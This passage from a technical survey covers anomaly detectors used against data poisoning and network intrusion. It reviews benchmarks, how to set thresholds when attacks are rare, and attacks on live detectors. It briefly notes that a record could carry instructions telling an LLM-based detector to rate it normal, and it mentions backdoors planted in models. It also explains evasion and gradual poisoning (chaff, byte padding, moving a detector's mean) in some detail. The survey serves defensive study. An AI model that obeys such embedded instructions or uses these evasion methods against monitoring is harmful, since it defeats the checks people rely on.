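In prompting, the developer converts the data to text and asks the model whether anything is abnormal. LogPrompt, a detector for computer logs, worked best when the prompt included step-by-step rules for deciding. For measurements over time, SIGLLM can instead have the language model forecast the next values, and the anomaly score is the gap between the forecast and the actual values. Contrasting uses models such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. The detector checks, for example, whether a picture of a bottle is closer to the text "normal bottle" or "anomalous bottle". Comparing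 the picture with only the normal description worked less well.

Xu and Ding found that prompting a model without further training often gave poor results on data other than text. Their survey covers models of the GPT-4 generation, and current ones are far more capable. Cost remains a problem when the model has to read every record. An attacker could also write instructions to the model in a record, such as telling it to rate the record as normal.

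Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as Detector*, avoid both problems by having the language model write the detector. They give it summaries of normal data: the range and frequency of each feature's values, a graph of which features appear to depend on which, and a few representative records. The model writes a Python program that scores each record from 0 to 100 by adding up three parts. One penalises unusual values, and another uses the Mahalanobis distance. The third detects when a feature is abnormal but the features it depends on are normal, as when a machine overheats under a light load in a cool room. On 24 datasets, this approach did better overall than 15 other detectors.

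However, the summaries have to come from clean data, which was available in the experiments. The program also scores records one at a time, so it is likely to miss a group of plausible records that are suspicious only because there are so many of them.

### What the benchmarks show

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 algorithms on 57 datasets, in 98,436 experiments, and influenced the field for several years. Fourteen of the algorithms were unsupervised, meaning they used no labels, and none of these was reliably better than the others across the datasets.

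The detectors differed more clearly when the researchers generated anomalies of known types. LOF was the best unsupervised detector of local anomalies, which depart only slightly from a nearby group, and kNN was the best for global anomalies, which are far from everything else. LOF did poorly on clustered anomalies, as one would expect from its formula, and the one-class SVM was the best unsupervised method for them. For local and global anomalies, choosing the right unsupervised detector generally helped more than having some labelled examples.

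Han, Hu and colleagues also measured masking by copying the anomalies in each dataset. With six copies, the AUROC of the unsupervised methods fell by a median of 16.4%, while that of methods that learned from labelled anomalies barely changed.

ADBench's rankings may not generalise well. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *MacrOData* that ADBench's anomalies mostly resemble random noise spread across many features, which favours kNN. One version of a diffusion-based neural method that had topped ADBench turned out to rank points in exactly the same order as their average squared distance to their nearest neighbours.

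Ding and colleagues assembled 2,446 datasets and tested 14 methods. OutFormer, a network pretrained to detect outliers in new tables without further training, had the best average rank, 4.84. An ensemble of Gaussian mixtures was close behind at 4.88 but was much slower. The average ranks of LOF, kNN and isolation forest were 6.20, 6.68 and 9.56. Neural detectors trained separately on each dataset generally did worse than the older methods, largely because their results depended heavily on their settings.

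These rankings apply to novelty detection, since all the training data were clean. Bershtman and Cohen tested 18 methods on 47 of ADBench's datasets, with and without clean training data, and the rankings changed considerably. The table gives the mean AUROC, in percent, for some of the methods.

| Detector | Clean training data | Contaminated training data |
|---|---|---|
| kNN on original columns | 85.1 | 73.9 |
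| LOF | 82.9 | 65.4 |
| Isolation forest | 79.6 | 76.4 |
| PCA | 76.7 | 72.5 |
| One-class SVM | 75.6 | 70.1 |
| Deep SVDD | 74.7 | 70.9 |
| ZEN | 85.2 | 79.7 |
| FOCUS (ZEN with fine-tuning) | 85.9 | 80.0 |

LOF lost more than 17 points and kNN more than 11. Neither formally requires clean data, but a bad example in the training set gives similar bad examples a close neighbour, which makes them look normal. Isolation forest lost only about 3 points and became the best of the established methods. The two columns are based on different splits of the data, so contamination may not explain all of each drop, but the change in ranking is large enough to matter.

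The contamination in these tests was also accidental, not designed to fool a detector. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that when researchers deliberately added bad points to the training data, the detectors' ranking again differed substantially from their ranking on clean data. Some distance and density detectors performed much worse when the added points resembled normal data and amounted to 10% of the clean training set.

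Repeated rows complicate all such comparisons. Deng (2026), in *When Identical Rows Disagree*, examined 690 of MacrOData's datasets and found that 355 had identical rows in the training and test data. In 137, at least one test anomaly was identical to a training point treated as normal, so no detector could tell them apart. Counting each distinct row once changed which of four detectors ranked first on 30 datasets. Bershtman and Cohen found a similar flaw in ADBench's official code, which duplicated the rows of twelve small datasets before splitting them into training and test data. Small differences between detectors in published rankings therefore deserve little weight.

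Having a few labelled examples doesn't settle which detector to use either. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares methods that learn from a small number of such examples. In that comparison, a neural detector called GANomaly ranked first of 17 methods on a fraud dataset but last on datasets about donors and forest cover.

### Choosing a detector

The choice of detector depends mostly on whether the defender has clean data. With a trusted set, kNN is simple and strong on tabular data, and LOF is worth trying when normal groups differ in density. A pretrained detector such as OutFormer may do better than either. Without a trusted set, isolation forest is a safer default, and ZEN is a promising newer option. Clean data are rare in practice, so a defender who isn't sure the data are clean should plan for contamination.

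The choice of detector also depends on the type of data. For ordinary tables, the older methods remain competitive, as *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) also observes. They struggle with raw text, images and networks of connections because they can't capture complicated relationships among features, as Yuan and Wu explain in *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022). For these data, it is usually better to compute representations with a pretrained model and apply kNN or the Mahalanobis distance to them. In a labelled training set, a defender can do this separately for each label.

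The number of features narrows the choice further. Kernel density estimation is practical with only a handful of features. The Mahalanobis distance can handle more, but estimating its covariance matrix reliably requires many more points than features. With hundreds of features, PCA can reduce them first, provided the anomaly doesn't lie in the components PCA discards. Isolation forest stays fast, but many of its random cuts fall on irrelevant features and don't help isolate anomalies.

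A defender who expects planted groups should also count exact duplicates before running any detector, then score each distinct row once so that copies don't make one another look normal. The counts are worth keeping because 500 identical transactions could be ordinary business or an attack. This step doesn't remove near-duplicates. For those, the defender can set k in a neighbour method above the size of the largest group an attacker could plausibly plant, though some small legitimate groups will then need a manual check.

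## Setting the threshold when bad data are rare

In the earlier example of 10,000 points, 1% were bad and about seven in ten flags were false. Attacks are often much rarer than 1%, and a defender has to account for that when choosing the threshold.

### Why most alarms are false

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) assumed that a small computer network writes 1,000,000 log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting 10 records. The probability P(I) that a randomly chosen record is affected by an intrusion is therefore 20 in a million, or 0.00002.

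Write A for an alarm. Then P(A|I) is the recall, P(A|¬I) is the false positive rate, and P(I|A) is the precision. Bayes' theorem gives:

P(I|A) = P(I) P(A|I) / [P(I) P(A|I) + P(¬I) P(A|¬I)]

With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the share of alarms that are real is 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001), or about two-thirds. A day's records would produce 20 true alarms and 10 false ones. If recall drops to 0.7, there are 14 true alarms and still 10 false ones, so 58% are real. But if recall is perfect and the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, there are 20 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only 2% are real.

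Harmless records outnumber intrusive ones by about 50,000 to 1 here. For at least half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate can be no higher than about the contamination rate times the recall.

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Studies of power station and paper mill operators suggested to him that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. In the published results he reviewed, every anomaly detector had a false positive rate at least ten times too high for his scenario. Those detectors are now over 25 years old, but the same arithmetic applies to new ones.

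### The same arithmetic for a data filter

Suppose 250 of a developer's 100 million documents are poisoned. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. A filter that catches all 250 but has a 1% false positive rate also removes about a million good documents, so only about 0.025% of what it removes is bad. Reviewing the removed documents at one minute each would take an analyst more than 16,000 hours.

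This can still be a good filter, because nobody has to read what it removes. An analyst has to spend time on each false alarm, but a developer whose filter wrongly removes a document loses only that document and has 99 million others. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, measured the effect of such losses in three experiments on pictures paired with text. They randomly deleted as many examples as their own filter had removed, including about 4% to 5% of the clean data. The trained model's performance on ordinary inputs barely changed in two experiments and fell by less than three percentage points in the third, a drop within the variation between training runs.

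A data filter can therefore use a much lower threshold than an alarm system. But the developer can then learn little from the removed documents about whether anyone attacked. Finding that out requires a second, stricter threshold that selects a few documents for people to read.

### Losing rare but legitimate data

However, a filter's mistakes tend to fall on rare kinds of good data, such as the LaPerm among the cat photographs. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 chest scans, 50 of which show a rare disease. A filter might remove 1% of the good scans overall but 60% of those 50. Losing those 30 scans hardly affects the overall false positive rate, but it leaves the model only 20 examples of the disease to learn from.

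*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) measured a loss of this kind in C4, a large collection of web text for training language models. C4's creators had removed documents containing words on a blocklist. The researchers estimated each document's dialect with a statistical model trained on tweets. The blocklist had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English.

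Newer filters show a similar pattern. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American texts than White-aligned ones. It also found that many texts the statistical model linked to African American English contained none of the dialect's features, and some were lists of search terms and artists' names. The 42% figure is therefore only a rough measure of how much of the dialect C4 lost.

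These filters look for offensive or low-quality text, so the results don't show how much a poison filter would remove. There is little reason to expect an anomaly detector to do better, since it penalises rarity directly. The problem also extends beyond text. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) cites findings that common ways of cleaning tables remove data from historically disadvantaged groups and make the resulting models less fair.

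A developer can check for this by measuring the removal rate for each dialect, disease or source. Setting a separate threshold for each group would even out the losses, but it requires knowing which group each example belongs to. An attacker could also disguise poison as part of the group with the most lenient threshold.

### Choosing where to cut

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 examples, and the detector scores every bad example above every good one. Even with this perfect ranking, the result depends on how the defender sets the threshold. The table compares three rules for setting it.

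| Rule | No bad examples | 1,000 bad examples | 10,000 bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 5% | Removes 5,000 good | Removes all bad and 4,000 good | Leaves 5,000 bad |
| Assume 1% are bad and remove 1.5 times that share | Removes 1,500 good | Removes all bad and 500 good | Leaves 8,500 bad |
| Use the score that 1% of trusted clean examples exceed | Removes about 1,000 good | Removes all bad and about 990 good | Removes all bad and about 900 good |

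Removing a fixed share of the data is simple, but it fails if the attacker plants more than that share. When Li and colleagues poisoned 20% of a dataset, removing 5% left the attack working 97.6% of the time.

Removing a multiple of an assumed contamination rate leaves some room for ranking errors. Researchers who plant the poison themselves can base this calculation on the true rate, which a real defender doesn't know. For example, *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) mixes 592 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones in one test, and bases the removal budget for a filter called Spectral Signatures on the resulting rate of 16.5%.

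Estimating the rate from the data is possible but imprecise. Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, score each point with ten detectors, group points with similar scores, and estimate how likely the most extreme groups are to be anomalous. On 22 datasets, their estimates were off by 2.6 percentage points on average, compared with 3.3 for the best of 21 other methods. An error of that size may be acceptable when 10% of the data are bad, but not when 0.01% are. By default, the method also assumes only a 1% chance that the data contain no anomalies, which is too low for a training set that may not have been attacked.

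With a trusted set, the defender can control the false positive rate without knowing the contamination rate. Conformal p-values do this with any detector. If the trusted set has n examples X₁ to Xₙ, none of them used to train the detector, the p-value of a new point x is:

p(x) = (1 + number of trusted examples with s(Xᵢ) ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

With 999 trusted examples, a point that outscores all but four of them has a p-value of 5/1,000, or 0.005. A good point from the same source as the trusted examples is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 1% chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less. Flagging every point with a p-value that low therefore keeps the expected false positive rate to at most 1%.

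Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that this guarantee is an average over all the trusted sets a defender might have drawn. With 999 examples and a 1% target, the actual rate typically varies by about 0.3 percentage points either way, and an unlucky defender could get 1.5%. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that make the guarantee hold for most individual defenders, though this sometimes lowers recall.

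The trusted set also has to be large. With n trusted examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 of them. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) targeted a 1% false positive rate after checking only 50 examples, and the method detected nothing.

If the trusted set contains bad examples, they usually score high and push the threshold up. In tests on six image datasets, Bashari and colleagues found that 5% contamination cut the false positive rate from the intended 1% to 0.4%. A clean set would have nearly doubled recall. Deleting the top-scoring 5% of the trusted set overcorrected, because some of the deleted examples were good, and the false positive rate rose to 3.6%. Having people check the 50 highest-scoring examples and deleting only the confirmed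 outliers worked better. This raised recall by 79%, with a false positive rate of 0.8%, but people have to recognise the bad examples, and they often can't recognise clean-label poisons.

Calibration also fails when the new data differ from the data used to set the threshold. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors on records of AI agents' actions. With a threshold fixed in training, one detector flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions of the kinds it was trained on. When they left web tasks out of its training, it flagged 10.6% of the harmless web sessions.

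A threshold set to flag 1% of good data still removes about 1% of a dataset with no poison. To avoid this, the defender can limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged points that are good. To keep this rate at or below a chosen level q, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all m points, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most kq/m, and flags the k points with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit holds on average with conformal p-values. In a clean dataset every flag is false, so the probability that the procedure flags anything is at most q. But when poison is rare, the procedure needs a very large trusted set. Flagging 250 documents out of 100 million with q = 10% requires p-values of 0.00000025 or less, and therefore about 4 million trusted documents.

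A defender without a trusted set can look for a gap in the scores and set the threshold there. This works for the ten accounts in the login example, where the distances from the median jump from 2 to 39. But large datasets usually have a long tail of unusual but good points, and a few hundred poisoned points can fall within that tail without leaving a gap.

A method that looks for a separate group of suspicious points can also find one in clean data. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that a clustering filter flagged up to 3% of clean CIFAR-10 images, depending only on the random seed used in training. On a set of chest X-rays, it flagged no clean images with any of the five seeds. Li and colleagues' filter, which adapts the amount it removes to the data, removed 5% to 10% of clean datasets from a single source and 20% of a clean mixture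 of sources. It also missed the poison at all four poisoning rates they tested below 5%. Before relying on such a filter, a defender should run it on data that are probably clean. *GradSentry* (2026) includes this test. On several datasets, two other filters removed much more clean data than its own method did.

### Why a high AUROC can mislead

The AUROC averages recall over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%. If a security team can tolerate a rate of only 0.1%, the usable part of the ROC curve contributes at most 0.001 to the AUROC.

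Suppose detector A scores 1% of the good points above every bad point, and the rest of the good points below every bad one. Its AUROC is 0.99, but at any false positive rate below 1% its recall is zero. Detector B scores half of the bad points above everything else and can't distinguish the other half from good points. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but it finds half of the bad points with no false alarms. B is much better for alerting an analyst, but A is better for filtering a large dataset, because it can remove all the bad data along with only 1% of the good data.

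One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.879. At the threshold set in training, its recall was 77% and its false positive rate was 19%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every attack detected. If only 0.1% were attacks, its precision would fall to 0.4%. This problem is often hidden in testing because attacks are too common in the test sets. In the earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test examples.

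Frequent decisions make the problem worse. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) describes a monitor for a surgical robot that makes 15,850 decisions an hour. Even a 1% false positive rate would produce about 158 false alarms an hour.

Average precision, which averages precision over levels of recall, is more informative than AUROC when bad points are rare. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) gives a simulated example with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of only 0.32. But average precision depends on the contamination rate of the test set, so a score from a test set that is half attacks is a poor estimate of the average precision on data in which attacks are rare.

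The most useful figure is the recall at a false positive rate the defender can tolerate. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting it, according to *Beyond AUROC* (2026). *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) reports it for malicious circuitry hidden in chip designs. Its best classifier found 56% of the malicious components at a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, and 69% at 0.5%. It found no more at 1%, so a defender would gain nothing from the extra false alarms.

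Measuring a very low false positive rate takes a lot of clean data. Another detector in Abbasi and colleagues' tests flagged none of 825 harmless sessions, but its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%. A tester would need about 300,000 clean examples with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that a detector meets Axelsson's target of 1 in 100,000.

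## Running a detector on live data that an attacker can influence

A developer can filter a training set once, before using it, but a live detector has to judge events as they arrive, and the intruders it is meant to catch produce some of them. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, observed that 23 years after Denning's design, hardly anyone was using machine learning to detect network intrusions in practice. The tool they found in use was Snort, which matches signatures.

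### Why live anomaly detection is hard

Sommer and Paxson gave five reasons why detecting intrusions is harder than tasks at which machine learning was already succeeding, such as recommending products.

Errors do more harm in intrusion detection than in product recommendation, where a shopper can ignore a bad suggestion. An analyst has to investigate false alarms, and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. False alarms easily outnumber real ones when attacks are rare, as Axelsson calculated.

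A machine can do some of the checking. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) proposed sending each flagged request to a second copy of the server, fitted with monitoring software that detects signs of a successful attack. With one such monitor, the copy takes 44 times as long to respond. If the detector flags 0.1% of requests, the average response time rises by only about 4%, but if it flags 6.6%, the average almost quadruples. The monitor also detects only certain classes of attack.

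Training data are hard to get. Organisations hesitate to share real traffic because it may contain private information, and their own records may include attacks that nobody noticed.

There is also a gap between "unusual" and "malicious". A sudden large upload could be data theft or a new backup system.

Network traffic varies widely, even when averaged over long periods. Sommer and Paxson cite 1989 measurements of an Ethernet network that show similar bursts in packet counts per hundredth of a second and per 100 seconds. If the fluctuations were independent, averaging 10,000 consecutive readings would cut their standard deviation by a factor of 100. In such bursty traffic, the variance of an average over m readings falls only in proportion to m^(−β), where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.4, the same averaging cuts the standard deviation by a factor of only about 6.

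Evaluating a detector properly requires realistic traffic with the attacks labeled. According to Cretu and colleagues, the main public dataset was almost a decade old in 2008 and had so many flaws that researchers increasingly agreed to ignore new results based on it.

Sommer and Paxson concluded that machine learning is better at finding variants of known attacks than at finding new ones. A classifier is trained on examples of every class it must recognise, whereas an anomaly detector is trained only on normal examples and flags everything else. This works well only if the detector's model of normal activity is very precise or its mistakes have minor consequences.

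In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) trained a simple detector only on normal web requests and tested it on attacks based on 20 software exploits. It detected an average of 98.7% of the attacks across false positive rates below 1%. So an anomaly detector can find attacks it has never seen, at least when the normal requests all come from one research institute and the attacks come from a public testing toolkit. A large company's traffic would be more varied.

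Use of machine-learning detectors has grown since 2010. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (August 2026) describes them as increasingly common in the systems that run water plants and other infrastructure. This fits Sommer and Paxson's point about variable traffic, because a pump that repeats the same cycle every day is easier to model than an office network. But wider use doesn't show that these detectors are good at finding new attacks.

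### Making an attack look normal

An attacker can get past a live detector by disguising the attack, which is known as evasion, or by corrupting what the detector learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) calls these exploratory and causative attacks. Switching off retraining protects a detector from further corruption but does not prevent evasion.

The difficulty of evading a detector depends on what it measures. Payl, one of the detectors that Cretu and colleagues tested, compares how often each byte value occurs in a packet with how often it occurs in normal packets. Suppose a 100-byte attack contains 50 copies of a byte value that normally makes up 2% of a packet. An attacker can bring its share down to 2% by adding 2,400 bytes with other values. Because Payl keeps a separate profile for each packet length, the attacker also has to match the profile for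 the new length.

A detector that counts sequences of bytes is harder to fool. Matching its profile exactly is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case. But an attacker doesn't need an exact match, and Kloft and Laskov note that approximations work well enough in practice for short sequences.

Physical systems constrain attackers further. If a tank is filling, for example, a false level reading has to rise at a plausible rate and match what the pumps and valves are doing. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* cites work by Erba and colleagues showing that realistic attacks must respect such constraints. But it also cites Zizzo and colleagues, who misled detectors even when the attacker controlled only some of the variables.

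Attackers can also cause false alarms by sending large amounts of harmless data that looks suspicious, until the operator gives up and turns the detector off.

### Gradually moving a detector's idea of normal

Many live detectors retrain regularly because normal activity changes, for example when a company installs new software. If a detector learns from whatever it accepts, an attacker can change its model by sending data it will accept, without access to its stored data.

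Kloft and Laskov analysed this attack on a centroid detector, which represents normal activity by the mean of past points. Suppose the mean, c, comes from 1,000 points, and the detector accepts a new point x if it lies within a radius r of c. After accepting a point, the detector updates the mean:

c_new = c + (x − c)/1,000

The attacker wants the detector to accept an attack that lies 4r from the original mean. If they send it right away, the detector rejects it. Instead, the attacker sends a harmless point exactly r from the mean, in the direction of the planned attack. The detector accepts it, and the mean moves by r/1,000. The attacker then sends another point r from the new mean, and so on. After 3,000 points, the mean has moved 3r, and the attack is within the radius.

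This works because each new point has the same weight, however many came before it. If the detector instead keeps all past points, the attacker's ith point has a weight of only 1/(1,000 + i). For n original points, the distance moved, measured in radii, is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≈ ln(1 + i/n)

The attacker therefore needs about n(e^D − 1) points. Moving the mean by 3r takes about 1,000 × (e³ − 1), or 19,100.

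| Distance the mean must move | Points needed if each has weight 1/1,000 | Points needed if the detector keeps all past points |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| 3r | 3,000 | 19,100 |
| 5r | 5,000 | 147,000 |
| 10r | 10,000 | 22 million |

Keeping all past data makes the attack much harder, but it also slows the detector's response to legitimate changes. These changes can be large. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) reports that electrochemical drift shifted the normal level of some chemical sensors at a water-treatment test plant by 18 standard deviations. A detector that can't adapt to such a shift will raise constant false alarms, but the ability to adapt may also let an attacker gradually change what the detector treats as normal. The researchers left these sensors out of their detector's training.

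Kloft and Laskov also tested a detector that replaces the stored point most similar to each new one. The mean still moved in proportion to the number of points the attacker sent, even though this rule keeps the stored points diverse. With many features, it could move faster than under the fixed-weight rule. In tests on web requests, the attacker could get the exploits accepted by replacing between 2% and 35% of the initial number of points, which is 5 to 88 requests when 250 points are stored.

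Other detectors need their own calculations. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates how many poisoned points an attacker would need to fool LOF, the one-class SVM and DBSCAN (a clustering method). A defender can use such estimates to judge whether a detector is robust enough to deploy.

### When the attacker controls only part of the traffic

The calculation so far assumes that the attacker supplies every new point. In practice, normal traffic keeps arriving and pulls the mean back towards its original position. If a fraction ν of the new points comes from the attacker, and each new point has weight 1/n, Kloft and Laskov show that the expected distance moved after i points from all sources is

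E[Dᵢ] = (ν/(1 − ν)) × [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)ⁱ]

The bracket approaches 1 as i grows, so the expected distance never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii. It is bounded because the attacker's points always push the mean forward by the same amount, while normal points pull it back more strongly the farther it moves from them. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D.

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can therefore move the mean by only about 0.05r, and one who controls half can move it by r. Moving it by 3r requires more than 75% of the traffic. If the attacker controls 80% and n = 1,000, a 3r shift takes about 6,900 points, of which about 5,500 are the attacker's.

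Real attacks may need much less movement than 3r. The 20 exploits in Kloft and Laskov's tests lay 0.06r to 0.18r outside the boundary, so the formula predicts that an attacker would need to control 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic. The predictions were accurate in simulations. For the most distant exploit, the attack worked with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. For the closest, it worked with 6% and failed with 4.5%. An attacker might manage 6% on a small company's website, but doing so on a very busy one would be expensive.

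The limit depends on the detector continuing to accept normal points. If the mean moves so far that some normal points fall outside the radius, the detector rejects them, and they no longer pull the mean back. Kloft and Laskov therefore recommend stopping updates when the false positive rate exceeds a set threshold. In their tests, the rate started at about 0.1%, and 0.5% was a reasonable threshold. They suggest holding new data, for example for a day, to measure the rate before training on the data.

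This rule needs a reliable way to tell which alarms are false. The experiments used a separate set of normal requests for this purpose. A company would need a similar set that the attacker can't influence, and would have to keep it up to date.

### Making principal components harder to poison

Detectors based on principal components, the directions along which data vary most, are vulnerable to a different form of gradual corruption. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) examines one that monitored Abilene, a backbone network connecting 12 sites. The detector was meant to catch denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic. It described normal traffic with four principal components and flagged five-minute intervals that didn't fit them.

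In the assumed scenario, the attacker has compromised one site and plans to flood the route from there to another site. During the week before the flood, the attacker adds junk traffic, called chaff, along this route, and adds more when traffic is already heavy. This makes traffic on the route more variable. When the detector retrains, its principal components shift towards the route, and the later flood looks like normal variation.

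Without chaff, the detector missed 4% of floods. Chaff that increased average traffic on the affected links by 4% doubled the miss rate, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. The attacker could also increase the chaff slowly, which the researchers call a "Boiling Frog" attack. Raising traffic by 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection. Huang and colleagues show that slower increases take many more weeks but are less conspicuous. Using more principal components did not protect the detector.

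The next year, the same group proposed a defence called *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009). It replaces ordinary PCA with a version that measures variation by the median absolute deviation instead of the variance, and it sets the threshold using a distribution with longer tails than a bell curve.

A simplified example shows why it helps to measure spread by the median absolute deviation. Suppose traffic on the target route follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, while another traffic pattern has a standard deviation of 10. The attacker adds 50 units of chaff in a random 10% of intervals. The route's standard deviation rises to about 16, so ordinary PCA now ranks the route above the other pattern. Its median absolute deviation rises only from 3.4 to about 3.9, still well below the other pattern's 6.7.

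In the *ANTIDOTE* experiments, poisoning distorted the robust model much less than the ordinary one, and the robust detector kept a better balance between missed attacks and false alarms. It lost little accuracy when there was no poisoning. The method is weaker if the attacker varies the chaff across most intervals, because that raises the median absolute deviation too. But this requires interfering with the network most of the time, which makes the attacker more likely to be discovered.

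### Voting among models trained on short time slices

Robust statistics have to be adapted to each detector, but Cretu and colleagues developed a method for cleaning training data that works with any detector that can label events as normal or abnormal. The method assumes that a given attack usually appears in only a short part of a long record.

They collected 500 hours of traffic from three servers and used it in three steps:

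1. They divided the first 300 hours into three-hour slices and trained a separate small model on each, which gave about 100 models.
2. Each model voted on every packet in the next 100 hours. If the share of models that called a packet abnormal exceeded a limit V, the researchers removed it.
3. They trained the final detector on the remaining packets and tested it on the last 100 hours.

With 100 equally weighted models and V = 35%, the vote keeps a packet if no more than 35 models flag it. If an attack has corrupted ten models, up to 90 others still flag its packets, so the vote removes them. The attack would have to corrupt about 65 models for the vote to keep its packets.

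The table shows the results for Payl and for Anagram, which looks at sequences of bytes.

| Detector | Server | Recall without cleaning | Recall with cleaning | False positive rate without cleaning | False positive rate with cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram | www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram | www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram | lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
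| Payl | www1 | 0% | 76.8% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl | www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| Payl | lists | 64.2% | 86.5% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

Without cleaning, Anagram missed every attack because it had learned them as normal. With cleaning, it caught them all, but its false positive rate rose, probably in part because the vote also removes rare but harmless packets. The test data for www1 contained 99 attack packets among about 775,000, so Anagram's false positive rate of 0.10% means about 775 false alarms, and only about 11% of its alarms were real. Payl's rate of 6.64% would mean over 51,000 false alarms.

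Voting fails when an attack is present all the time. Cretu and colleagues put one attack packet into every slice and into the data for the final model. Anagram's recall fell from 100% to 29% on www1, 38% on www and 36% on lists.

They proposed that organisations deal with such attacks by sharing models of the traffic their votes had removed. If one company's vote keeps an attack that another company's vote removed, the first company can use the shared model to find it. Sharing models of normal traffic would be less useful because normal traffic differs from site to site. An attacker would have to corrupt all the participating sites at once, though this might be feasible against a small group of similar companies.

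*Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, a later paper by the same group (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues), describes a system that aims to automate a detector's calibration and maintenance. According to Kloft and Laskov, the system uses earlier small models to clean the data for the newest one. They warn that an attacker who knows the earlier models could send points that all of them accept and so corrupt the next model. Voting is therefore better suited to removing brief attacks than to stopping a patient attacker who knows how it works.

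### Eleven detectors on water-treatment data

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* compared how well 11 detectors withstand corrupted training data. The researchers used about 450,000 readings from SWaT, a water-treatment test plant, of which 12% came from periods of attack. They trained the detectors on normal readings and contaminated these in three ways:

- Random injection added randomly chosen attack readings, labelled as normal.
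- Targeted injection added the attack readings closest to the mean of the normal data.
- Feature noise slightly altered some of the normal readings.

The number of added or altered readings ranged from 1% to 10% of the clean training set. The table gives each detector's results on clean data and the largest drop in its F1 score under any contamination.

| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Attack readings missed with clean training data | Largest fall in F1 |
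|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences (LSTM-AE) | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| LOF | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angles between points (ABOD) | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder for single readings | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| kNN | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histogram for each feature (HBOS) | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| Distance to clusters (CBLOF) | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
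| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| Robust Mahalanobis distance (MCD) | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

Random injection did the most damage overall. Adding 1% cut LOF's F1 score from 0.876 to about 0.40, kNN's from 0.848 to 0.34 and the sequence autoencoder's from 0.881 to 0.44. Targeted injection was often milder at low levels, but it severely damaged LOF, kNN and ABOD at higher levels. Feature noise had little effect, but this was a weak test because the noise's standard deviation was only 15% of each feature's own.

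Isolation forest performed no worse when its training data were poisoned, but it missed 42% of attack readings even when they were clean. PCA and the one-class SVM offered a better compromise between accuracy and robustness in these tests.

PCA's stability in the water-treatment study doesn't contradict Rubinstein and colleagues' results, because the attacks were very different. Rubinstein and colleagues' chaff exploited the way PCA selects its components, while the water-treatment study added attack readings without tailoring them to any detector.

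The large falls for LOF and kNN may partly reflect the test's design. The researchers split these detectors' data at random, so the training set could contain a near-copy of an attack reading in the test set, recorded moments earlier or later. An attack unlike any in the training data might be easier to detect. However, the researchers set every threshold with clean, labelled data, which a plant with corrupted logs may not have.

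### Spotting corruption and retraining safely

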